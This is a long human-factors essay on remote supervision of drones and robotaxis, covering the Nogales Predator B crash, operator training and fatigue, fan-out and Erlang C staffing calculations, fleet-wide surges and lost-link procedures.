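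At 3 a.m. a pilot who had flown two hours that evening took over again. Soon afterwards the lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot asked the agent to move and phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp. The pilot then hurriedly switched consoles without using the checklist. The lever was in the middle position, which closed the fuel valve.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators had no use for it. A lower display showed engine warnings among several others, in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The pilot wrongly concluded that this console had locked up as well. The NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

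Instead, the pilot and the technician shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to climb and circle by itself until they could reconnect. Without engine power, it glided down and hit the ground at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The instructor, who came in after the shutdown, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong position.

The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, which had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. Five of those were training flights, all in the real aircraft because no simulator was available. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, the pilot had not completed five training events, including handing over control on the ground and in the air. Customs and Border Protection had verbally approved the pilot to fly, provided an instructor was in the station.

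The NTSB officially attributed the crash to the skipped checklist and the absent instructor, with the lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. But its first recommendation was to change the design so that nobody could stop the engine by accident. I think that priority is right, because hurried people sometimes skip checklists, and a system that blocks the transfer of control until the levers match still works when they do. After the crash, the NTSB learned of a proposal for such a block, but in October 2007 it still could not judge the result because neither General Atomics nor Customs and Border Protection had released the design details that investigators requested.

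A similar failure in July 2004 had been a warning. A Coast Guard crew switched control of the Altair, a very similar drone, between stations, and its engine stopped because a fuel control was in the wrong position. The crew had enough height to restart it. Williams described what appears to be the same event in the 2004 review, 16 months before Nogales. In April 2006, the month of the crash, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) listed transfer of control among three main flight-control problems.

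Robotaxi workstations have no condition lever to control fuel, but they can have the same fault. Tesla's remote staff can advise a car, nudge it or drive it, and the fault would recur if a key did one thing while they advised and another while they drove.

Distinct alarms would also have helped at Nogales, though alarms can interfere with each other. In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2009), Birsen Donmez, Cummings and Hudson Graham tested sound alerts with 39 military personnel in a simulator. Some heard a continuous sound that changed as a drone strayed from its course, and others heard ordinary separate alerts. The continuous sound made reactions to course errors 1.9 seconds (19%) faster, but it interfered with a different alert for late arrivals. Designers therefore have to test all the sounds together.

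### How long it takes to understand a scene

Drone pilots get a briefing when they take over a shift, but robotaxi assistants who work from a queue see each street scene without being told what led up to it. Companies also measure how quickly the assistants respond.

In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how quickly people can take in traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and judged their relative speeds. Placements improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds.

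The study was about drivers taking back control of automated cars on a highway, which differs from a blocked city street. Still, it suggests that an assistant who answers in three seconds may know where things are but not how fast they are moving. Waymo's replay of recent video should help, as should asking the assistant questions that do not depend on speed, since the car's sensors measure speed far better than a person watching a screen.

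Assistants also see and hear different things at different companies. Motional's staff get the exterior camera and sensor feeds but no view or sound from the cabin, while Tesla's can talk with riders. Sound helps when a siren is approaching from behind a building, but a talking passenger may distract an assistant who is judging a gap in traffic.

Few tests of complete remote-assistance workstations have been published, and some were done very early in the design process. Carmen Kettwich, Andreas Schrank and Michael Oehl (2021), for example, had 13 public-transport control-center professionals evaluate a clickable mock-up for supervising automated shuttles, and the professionals rated it well. Their ratings can help identify confusing screens, but a mock-up with no moving traffic can't show how often people would give a wrong answer.

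### When "No" is the easy answer

The wording of a question can make errors more likely, as with the Austin question that combined "is this a school bus" with "are its signals active". The frequency of each answer can also make errors more likely. If nearly every bus in these queries turns out to be parked, assistants get used to answering "No".

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied this effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The same people, searching the same kind of image, missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did, because they had learned not to expect a tool.

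Some of those misses may come from people pressing the wrong button. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that with harder images it persisted even when people could correct themselves. An undo button is cheap and worth having, but it helps only if the operator uses it before the car moves.

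Nobody outside Waymo knows how often the right answer to its school bus question is "Yes", so the Austin error may have had another cause. But the effect shows a weakness in how companies score their staff. Suppose 1,000 questions include ten buses with active signals, and an assistant misses three of them and gets everything else right. The assistant is 99.7% correct but has released a car past a loading school bus three times. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and a high score on both could hide this pattern, so the company should count missed signals separately.

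A better screen would have the assistant choose among "signals active", "signals off" and "can't tell", with each option taking the same effort to select. To avoid giving assistants a reason to guess, "can't tell" should keep the car waiting and pass the question to someone else without hurting the assistant's score.

### Two shuttle crashes and their hand controllers

Low-speed automated shuttles usually carry an attendant who can take over, often with a hand-held controller because the shuttles have no steering wheel or pedals. On November 8, 2017, a truck backed into a shuttle carrying seven passengers in Las Vegas. According to METRO Magazine's *NTSB completes Las Vegas autonomous shuttle crash investigation* (2019), the probable cause included the truck driver's actions and the attendant's lack of easy access to the manual controller, which was in a storage space. The shuttle's operator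 afterwards told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

In Orlando on November 4, 2023, a self-driving shuttle collided with a city bus after the shuttle's attendant took over. TTNews' *Orlando's Self-Driving Shuttle Restarts* cites a police report that the attendant started the shuttle at a stop signal and guided it into the path of the turning bus. The shuttle had minor damage and nobody was hurt. ClickOrlando's *BEEP BEEP* (2024) reports that the city's review named the attendant as one of the factors in the crash.

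Some accounts also blame a game controller for the crash, but the public accounts do not report that the attendant pressed the wrong button or that the device responded badly. Attendants on this service had a device resembling a game controller, and the operator, Beep, had chosen a wired Xbox One controller for its shuttles in nearby Lake Nona. Beep's chief executive told WDBO that the Xbox controller was a user-friendly way to move a vehicle with no pedals or steering wheel. The attendant may have misread the signal, in which case a steering wheel would not have helped. The crash also provides little evidence about remote work, because the attendant was aboard.

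A game controller can suit some tasks. The US Navy uses Xbox controllers to turn the camera masts on some submarines, and young sailors learn them quickly. But a steering mistake can cause a collision, which is much harder to put right than a camera pointed the wrong way. A company that wants to use a game controller for driving should test it on that task against a wheel and pedals.

### Pilots, drone pilots and enlisted operators

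The Air Force at first staffed its Predators with officers who had trained on crewed aircraft. Demand for drones soon required more of these pilots than the service had, and many of them wanted to return to crewed aircraft. In 2009 the service began testing a course for officers with no military flying background, and it then created a separate career for drone pilots. Trainees flew a light aircraft for about 40 hours before moving to simulators and the drone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2014 that training a drone pilot cost about $65,000 on average, compared with $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft.

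The Army went further and gave the job to enlisted soldiers. Michael Barnes and colleagues examined that choice for the Army in 2000, using data from 70 soldiers and experts. They found no evidence that future Army drone missions required trained aviators, but recommended simulators to help novices learn experts' thinking skills.

In *Operator Selection for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2011), Andy McKinley and colleagues gave eight tasks relevant to drone work to 30 people, divided into pilots, experienced video game players and a control group. Pilots did best at managing several things at once, while gamers did best at finding and tracking targets. Both groups beat the controls at landing a simulated drone. With about ten people per group, the results are suggestive at most, but they fit the idea that different parts of the job need different people.

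The accident figures do not show who makes the best operator. The Army, which used enlisted operators, had a lower share of human-error accidents than the Air Force, but the two services' aircraft, missions, landing methods and reporting rules also differed. Comparing the Army's two drones, the Hunter and the Shadow, is more informative because enlisted soldiers operated both. Human factors played a part in 47% of Hunter accidents and 21% of Shadow accidents. Hunter pilots stood beside the runway and landed by eye with a hobbyist-style controller, on which left and right were reversed whenever the aircraft flew toward them. The Shadow landed automatically. Without the ten Hunter accidents caused by take-off and landing errors, human factors would have played a part in five of the remaining 22, or 23%, almost the same share as the Shadow's.

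That suggests the task matters more than the operator's background, although the Hunter and Shadow also differed in other ways. Officers from both career paths have flown the Reaper, so the Air Force could run a better test by comparing their accidents per flight hour on similar missions. It would need to allow for the former fighter pilots' greater experience.

Operators also have to keep training after they are selected. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that, on average, only 35% of pilots in the seven Air Force drone units it examined had completed the training for all their required missions. Good selection does not make up for inexperienced instructors, and the Army had waived entry requirements for about 40% of the drone operators on its instructor course.

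### How robotaxi companies qualify their staff

The letters that Aurora and six other companies sent Senator Markey describe similar stages of training but give few measurements.

| Company | Licence and driving record | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, at least five years' driving history, clean record | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill tests |
| May Mobility | US licence, driving-history check, remote operations experience | Multi-day boot camp, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles |
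| Motional | Not stated | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | Structured qualification, length not stated |
| Tesla | US licence held for at least three years, clean record | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, sign-off by a team lead |
| Waymo | Licence, at least five years' clean record | Separate certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
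| Zoox | Valid licence, record check | Initial training, with more when tools or service areas change |

The length of a training course, such as Motional's 60 days, is a poor guide to an operator's skill. Waymo certifies operators separately for each type of request, which is more promising because requests vary so much in difficulty. Its trainees practice on recordings of real events and must pass a test before handling each type. Waymo also screens applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition, which are relevant to reading signals and suggesting paths.

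Waymo's software gives each assistant only the tools they are certified to use, and assistants cannot change those permissions. At Nogales, a pilot was allowed to fly on a verbal approval despite gaps in the pilot's training record. A similar software lock would have prevented this, provided the record was accurate.

Waymo also decertifies assistants instantly for mistakes and requires remedial training before they return. This takes a dangerous assistant off the job quickly, but it may discourage people from reporting their own near misses. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations so that colleagues can learn from one person's error. Aurora investigates whether its tools or procedures contributed to the error, which can reveal problems that replacing the operator would not fix, such as the lever at Nogales.

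The dispute over licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. They must hold a valid Philippine licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains them on the road rules in the places its cars serve. Markey asked the companies whether every assistant must hold a licence and how they oversee staff abroad. At least four of the seven companies require a US licence.

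Requiring a US driver's license has some value. Aurora says the requirement lets it check applicants' driving records and exclude people with serious offenses. A license also suggests some familiarity with American roads, including yellow school buses with folding stop arms, which are rare in most of the world. But it does not show that someone can read a signal on a screen in a few seconds, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan. Waymo could address the dispute better by testing staff at every center on the same recorded cases and publishing the error rates. If the Philippine centers did as well on American signals and signs, the license would matter much less. If they did worse, the remedy would be more training or a different assignment of tasks.

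### Testing the workstation and its operators

A company can run the following test before launch and repeat it after any software change that affects which questions cars send, what assistants see or how cars respond to an answer. An update to the driving software can be such a change even if the workstation looks the same, because cars may then send questions that staff have rarely practiced answering.

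1. **Look for controls that change meaning.** List every button, key and lever, with what it does in each mode. Then try to switch modes with the controls in the wrong position, as the Nogales pilot did. The system should refuse, or put the vehicle in a safe state.

2. **Write down the effect of every answer.** Include a late answer, no answer and "can't tell". Ask several assistants who did not design the screen to explain what each reply will make the car do. If they disagree, rewrite the question.

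3. **Replay difficult cases without warning.** Mix recordings with known answers into realistic practice shifts, and keep the dangerous cases uncommon. Count dangerous misses separately from harmless errors that only keep a car waiting. If assistants miss none of *n* independent dangerous cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous cases with no misses. If one question in ten is dangerous, that means 3,000 questions, or 50 each for 60 assistants. This tests the workstation and the group. Five dangerous cases per person are too few to certify an individual, so supervisors need to keep adding test cases over the following months.

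4. **Break things during the test.** Freeze a camera image, blank a screen, sound two alarms together and make an assistant hand a case to a colleague. Record how long people take to notice the fault, and whether they identify it correctly. The Nogales pilot noticed the loss of height but misdiagnosed the cause.

5. **Compare the old and new versions.** Give assistants matched sets of cases on both, with half of them starting on the new one so that practice does not favor either. Decide before the test how many dangerous misses would stop the release. Faster answers should not compensate for more of them.

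6. **Restrict access until people pass.** Keep the new tool locked for each assistant who has not passed on it, including experienced staff. Habits from the old version can mislead them, as 519 hours on an aircraft without a condition lever may have misled the pilot at Nogales.

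## Deciding how many vehicles one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable standard, and much of the economic case for driverless fleets depends on it. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, points out that a company with one remote operator per car would save money only by paying its operators less than ordinary drivers. The US Air Force has wanted a higher fan-out for about 20 years, because its drones turned out to need more people than its crewed aircraft.

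### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for five minutes without help and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. The five minutes are its neglect time, and the one minute is its interaction time. While the drone flies alone, the operator can help five others for a minute each, then return to the first just as it needs attention again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 5/1 + 1 = 6

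Roboticists first proposed this formula for ground robots. It can be used to compare the benefit of a better vehicle with that of a better workstation. Doubling the neglect time to ten minutes raises the fan-out to 11, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. A remote driver can't neglect a moving car at all, so the fan-out for remote driving is one.

Six drones would keep the operator busy every second, and the operator could manage them only if they needed help one at a time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, that limit would allow only four drones, which take up 67% of the operator's time.

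Real vehicles also have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons. The operator needs time to work out a solution, which they count as part of interaction time. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed that this one needs anything. They add the second and third kinds of waiting to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

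If each drone waits 90 seconds, the fan-out is 5/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 3, half the original answer.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can handle, not as a prediction. Their caution is justified because vehicles wait longer in the queue as more are added, so a waiting time measured with four drones is too short to use in a calculation for ten.

### Four drones in a simulator

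Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones for a living. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses, in two half-hour sessions that ran several times faster than real time. The drones followed their planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the routes when threats appeared, managed the weapons and answered questions from a simulated commander.

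Three participants used each of the four versions of the planning display. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information as a timeline, and the third added computer recommendations for avoiding busy periods. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the standard scale of automation.

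Drones lost the most time when they needed help and the operator had not noticed. This wait averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue for the operator's attention and 82 seconds for interaction. In the busier session, adding waiting time to the formula cut the number of drones one person was predicted to supervise by 36% with the most automated display, and by as much as 67% with other displays.

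The computer's recommendations backfired because people who had them kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate attention. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these people were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Only three people used each display, too few to rank the designs with any confidence, but the result suggests that more decision support doesn't always raise the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

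Estimates from earlier simulations ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft per operator, and from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The wide range makes sense because the tasks and the automation differed. The FlyTrex employee who oversees up to ten delivery drones over Dallas has a very different job from someone choosing targets for four armed ones. A company therefore can't safely use another operation's ratio.

### One pilot and several Predators

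The Air Force uses the term multi-aircraft control for one pilot flying several drones. DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties* describes the first operational tests, over southern Nevada in September 2005. One pilot flew two Predators at once on the first two days and four on the next two. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours*, the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled.

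Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls, down from eight. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior acquisition officer, later suggested that sensor operators could do more of the work, handling simple jobs such as watching a site, with the pilot taking over for a strike. At that point, the Air Force had one console from which a pilot could control four Predators.

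The flights worked, but the staffing plan was not widely adopted. In May 2009, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, was still asking for each pilot to fly several drones at once, according to SatNews (2009). At the time, each Predator normally had its own crew and ground control station.

Circling drones have a long neglect time, so a pilot can manage several of them until two become busy at the same time. Modelers who checked their estimates with serving drone pilots predicted a low workload for one or two aircraft in quiet flight. In their model, clashes between tasks increased quickly from the third aircraft on, and a pilot with four was overloaded 21% of the time. The Air Force could avoid this by handing a busy drone to another pilot, but it would then need spare pilots on duty, which reduces the saving.

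The saving was also a small share of total staffing. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018) quotes General Steven Kwast's estimate that it took about ten people to operate one drone at any given time, compared with roughly 1.5 people per aircraft in crewed aviation. If one of those ten is the pilot, four drones need 40 people, including four pilots. Giving all four drones to one pilot removes three people, or 7.5%.

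The latest publicly reported step came on December 6, 2023, when a special operations crew at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers (Roza, 2024, *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*). The crew was the standard pair of a pilot and a sensor operator, which made this more ambitious than the 2005 test, where five people controlled four drones. It was a demonstration, though, and an ordinary Reaper mission still has a pilot and a sensor operator for each aircraft.

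### Too little work

An operator can also have too little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time.

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that each person supervised four drones. The drones needed human input only 5% of the time, but most people found ways to interact with them 11% of the time. They also read books, checked their phones and got up for snacks.

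Some participants performed well despite frequent distraction. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second-best scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of the session. That participant switched back to the drones regularly enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time. Cummings suggested that occasional busywork or distraction might help people stay alert.

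That seems reasonable for routine work, but participants earned their scores by finding and destroying targets. A good score does not show that a distracted operator would notice a rare emergency, such as a failing engine, in time.

In Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), 131 people spent two hours on an undemanding simulation with several drones. Their accuracy on the harder surveillance task declined over time, especially among those whose automated aid was less reliable. People's performance can therefore decline even when they have little to do.

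Adding vehicles to keep a supervisor from getting bored can also make problems harder to notice. Most of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured came from people not noticing a problem among only four drones. If four drones need 5% of a person's time, 56 would need 70%, which is just within the usual limit, but the waiting would probably be much worse. A company can avoid this by having vehicles request help, so that nobody has to watch for problems, but it then depends on the vehicles to detect when they need help.

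### Tired crews and long shifts

Predator crews worked shifts of up to 12 hours, often at night, because their missions ran around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream* describes two surveys of these crews in 2006. The first found more fatigue, emotional exhaustion and burnout than among the crews of other aircraft in high demand. The Air Force then changed the shift schedules, but the second survey's results were "essentially unchanged". Nearly half of the crew members met a diagnostic threshold for daytime sleepiness.

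A survey of 172 Air Force shift workers in 2004 and 2005 may help explain why the new schedules did not help. People in a drone squadron were more tired than those in a squadron with crewed aircraft, and the mechanics were as tired as the crews. Mechanics do not watch a video feed all shift, so the cause was more likely the workload or a shortage of people, neither of which would be fixed by rearranging the same people's hours.

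The letters that Aurora and the other companies sent Senator Markey describe a wide range of working hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days at a time | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, in the daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of work in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
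| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Staff can log out when tired |
| Zoox | Not stated | Regular breaks and lunch, lengths not stated |

Motional and Nuro gave no hours.

Aurora's shifts are as long as the longest Predator shifts, which deserves attention given what happened to those crews. Long shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, and Aurora lets staff report fatigue without punishment. But workload matters as well as shift length. Over 12 hours, staff may get bored if they answer only a few requests an hour, or exhausted if they answer them continuously. Aurora did not say which is closer to its staff's experience.

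May Mobility is the only company that described a break at a fixed interval. In a four-hour simulated drone mission run for the US military, performance began to decline after 15 minutes and leveled off by 45 minutes, whether the workload was high or low. If remote assistants respond similarly, much of the decline will have happened before May Mobility's break at 75 minutes. They may respond differently, because answering separate requests is more varied than watching one mission.

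Waymo lets its assistants log out whenever they are tired, and its software then immediately stops sending them requests. This is useful, but tired people often misjudge how tired they are, so Waymo would do well to add compulsory breaks.

Waymo's centers in the Philippines may have an advantage here because staff there could cover the American night during their own afternoon and evening. In winter, 9 p.m. in California is 1 p.m. the next day in Manila. Waymo has not said whether it assigns shifts this way.

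### A call center for cars

Rudin and colleagues found that assigning each assistant a fixed set of cars takes more staff as the fleet grows, and leaves people with little to do when demand is low. A shared queue needs fewer people, but they monitor the cars less closely.

A queue also works better if somebody else watches the fleet as a whole. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) give this job to a fleet manager, who looks for anything abnormal, prioritizes requests and passes them to remote operators. Each remote operator deals with only one car at a time. The jobs are separate because understanding one difficult scene takes so much attention that the same person cannot also oversee the fleet. In a very small fleet, one person might do both jobs, but then nobody watches the other cars while that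 person is helping one.

With a shared queue, the staffing problem is much like a call center's. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and the manager needs enough people to keep the wait short. Call centers calculate the probability that a request has to wait using the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges.

Let *A* be the average amount of work, measured as the number of people it would keep busy, and *N* the number of people on duty. Then:

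A = requests per hour × hours per request

W = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

probability of waiting = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W)

average wait = probability of waiting × time per request / (N − A)

In a hypothetical fleet, 3,000 cars are in use, and each sends one request an hour that takes 30 seconds to answer. The requests add up to 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 assistants busy.

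| Assistants on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 5 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 36 | 69% | 3% | Under 0.1 seconds |

Exactly 25 assistants would not be enough, because they could never make up the time they sometimes spent idle during lulls, and the queue would keep growing. The first few extra assistants shorten the wait a lot, but further additions barely change it. The staffing level in the last row is still worth considering because it is the first that keeps assistants below the 70% limit. Its main benefit is better answers, since the wait was already short.

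If each car instead sent ten requests an hour and each took a minute, the same fleet would keep 500 people busy, or one for every six cars rather than one for every 120. This is the opening example again, with one minute of help after every five minutes alone. The assistants are no worse at their jobs, so staffing depends at least as much on the driving software as on the people.

Larger fleets also need fewer assistants per car to keep waits short. A fleet of 120 cars with the first set of rates would keep one person busy on average, but it would need three people on duty, or one for every 40 cars, to get the average wait down to 1.4 seconds. The fleet of 3,000 achieves almost the same wait with 30 assistants, or one for every 100 cars, because a lull in one part of a large fleet offsets a rush in another. A young company may therefore have a poor ratio only because its fleet is small.

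The formula treats all requests alike, but a car blocking an ambulance should not wait behind one with a dirty seat. Peng and colleagues built FleetAgent, an AI system that rates how urgently each car needs help, from 0 for a safe and efficient plan to 10 for an immediate danger. It also writes a short explanation of the scene to reduce the time an operator loses when switching between cars. The system took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, so it would save time only if it finished before the operator was free. Many of the bad driving plans in its training and test data were made by replacing a human driver's path with an unsuitable one, so it might do less well on the mistakes real robotaxis make.

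### Goodall's estimate for the whole country

Goodall used the Erlang C queueing formula to estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours.

That rate is out of date. It comes from Waymo's test cars in California in 2018 and measures how often their automated systems disengaged, not how often a driverless car requests advice. Waymo's cars now also request advice as a precaution.

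At Goodall's rates, three thousand cars in constant use would need help about eight times an hour, which would take less than one person's time. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for a fleet of that size. Some of them will be idle or dealing with crashes, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Waymo's cars probably need human attention far more often than Goodall assumed, even though their driving has improved since 2018.

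### What 43 cars per assistant means

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. This is a staffing ratio, not a measured fan-out, and no assistant looks after 43 cars. The 3,000 cars include those that are parked, charging or under repair, and the 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision.

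The ratio also isn't tied to any standard of performance. Waymo could double it by halving the number of assistants on duty, but cars would wait longer for help. To derive a fan-out from the ratio, Waymo would have to show how long cars wait and how often assistants give wrong answers at that staffing level. It treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, along with how often its cars request help.

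The published numbers can be used to estimate the most help the cars could be getting. Waymo's cars drive just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. Seventy assistants working without a break could spend only about 11 seconds on each mile, which takes a car several minutes to drive in a city. This strongly supports Waymo's statement that its assistants do not drive the cars remotely, although an assistant could still give a wrong answer about a school bus in 11 seconds.

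Chinese authorities and companies have been more willing to give ratios. In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that let fully driverless taxis in approved areas rely on remote safety staff, with no more than three cars per person. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it had one remote assistant for about 20 cars and was aiming for 30. The ministry's limit and Pony.ai's figure may refer to different jobs. Pony.ai's ratio also does not show that its cars need more help than Waymo's, because the companies may count cars and staff differently.

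### Testing a ratio

Rudin and colleagues conclude that no single ratio of vehicles to supervisors suits every operations center, and that each company should test its own. They describe two ways to do this.

One way to decide how many vehicles a person can supervise is to measure each operator's workload. Researchers who studied whether one person could supervise 100 robots split workload into thinking, physical effort, looking, listening and speaking. Measuring these separately would reveal, for example, that an operator has time to answer another request but is already listening to two people. A company can measure how often operators are overloaded in each of these ways, then reduce the number of vehicles per operator until overload is rare enough.

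The other way to set the ratio is to test the whole system. The Federal Aviation Administration does this for commercial drones. It asks the operator to choose a number of aircraft per pilot and demonstrate that the system works at that ratio over different routes and distances and in different weather. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a company could add vehicles until failures appear, and set its ratio near that point.

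I would want a larger margin than "near" implies.<br>

Serious failures are rare, so a short trial can easily finish without one even if each person is supervising too many vehicles. Trial shifts also seldom include the worst day of the year.

Hospitals have studied how many patients one nurse can care for. In one comparison that Rudin and colleagues cite, a ratio of eight patients per nurse had the lowest costs and the highest mortality of the ratios tested. In intensive care, survival dropped significantly once nurses' workload scores passed a certain threshold. Hospitals may therefore be able to detect understaffing earlier by measuring workload than by counting deaths. A robotaxi company could likewise track how busy its assistants are and how long its cars wait for help, and add staff before wrong answers start to cause crashes.

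### When a thousand cars ask at once

Erlang C works only if requests arrive independently. A power cut, flood or faulty software update can trigger help requests from hundreds of cars within seconds, as Waymo found during the San Francisco outage.

The same fleet of 3,000 cars has 36 assistants and usually makes 3,000 requests an hour. If it makes 1,000 more, spread randomly over the hour, the formula gives an average wait of about 6 seconds. If all 1,000 arrive together, the last of them waits about 14 minutes, and the queue takes about 45 minutes to clear because new requests keep joining it. The hourly total is the same in both cases, so a manager who plans from hourly averages will not anticipate the longer waits.

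This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each answer still takes 30 seconds. In an emergency, supervisors are likely to see stranger scenes and take longer to answer. If every request took a minute, handling ordinary demand alone would take 50 people, and the 36 on duty would never catch up.

Goodall gives a more extreme example, in which the authorities lock down Boston and its self-driving cars can no longer drive themselves. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road there at any moment. If each needed a remote driver, the 19,072 operators who could normally support the whole country would be far too few, even if all were on shift.

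Companies can absorb a smaller surge in some ways. Waymo can move work to another center and call in more assistants. Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff trained in several jobs, an idea they take from a Los Angeles hospital system. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. That limits new trips, but staff must still answer requests from cars already on the road.

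Hiring enough people for the worst minute would be wasteful. To answer all 1,000 requests within a minute, the example company would need about 500 assistants on top of the 25 that ordinary requests keep busy. On a normal day, its staff would work about 5% of the time, the same share as in the boredom experiment. The company would do better to reduce the number of requests, for instance by applying one answer about a closed road to every car nearby, and to make sure cars can wait somewhere safe.

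## Preparing for lost links and fleet-wide failures

Drone designers assume that a crew will sometimes lose contact with its aircraft, an event called a lost link. Before take-off, the crew stores a plan on board that the drone can carry out on its own. Robotaxi companies need similar plans for times when cars cannot reach a remote assistant, or when so many request help at once that most have to wait. A car's plan is harder to write because a car, unlike a drone, cannot circle while it waits.

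### What a drone does when its link fails

Details vary between aircraft, but a typical lost-link procedure has six steps.

1. The aircraft detects the gap. It normally receives a steady stream of messages from the ground control station, and it registers when they stop or arrive too garbled to use. The crew sees frozen video and old readings. The crew would see the same thing if only the signal from the drone had failed, in which case the drone would still be following commands.
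2. A timer runs. Brief gaps are common, for example when a banked wing blocks the antenna, so the drone carries on for a set time. At 200 knots it covers about three kilometers in 30 seconds. A longer timer lets it fly farther with nobody in control, while a very short one makes it abandon its task at every interruption.
3. The drone turns onto a preloaded route. It often climbs first, to clear high ground and improve radio reception. In US airspace, its transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic controllers, can switch to a code reserved for lost links.
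4. It circles in a holding area with few people below and good reception. A Reaper that has lost its satellite link can head for a point near its airfield, where the launch and recovery crew can reach it by direct radio.
5. The crew tries to reconnect through another antenna, satellite or ground station. It also calls air traffic controllers, who can keep other aircraft away if they know the drone's route.
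6. If nobody reconnects before fuel runs low, a drone that can land itself may do so at a prepared runway. For other drones, the plan may end in a deliberate crash in an empty area. Some test aircraft also carry a receiver that ends the flight on a radio command.

The termination receiver on a Global Hawk destroyed the drone in March 1999 when it picked up a termination signal over California. A team at a range in Nevada had sent the signal while testing its own equipment.

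### How an outdated route can cause a crash

Suppose a crew launches a drone from a valley with a stored route that brings it straight home at 9,000 feet if the link fails. Three hours later, an urgent request sends the drone across a ridge that rises to 10,500 feet. The crew flies it over the ridge, starts watching a road and forgets to change the stored route. If the link then fails, the drone turns for home at 9,000 feet and hits the ridge, although every part of it has worked as designed.

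Wind can also make a stored route outdated. A drone that cruises at 150 knots needs two hours to fly 300 nautical miles home in still air, but three hours against a 50-knot wind. If the crew planned for two hours, the drone may not have enough fuel to finish the route. Conditions on the ground can also change, and a crowd may gather by evening under a holding area that was empty in the morning.

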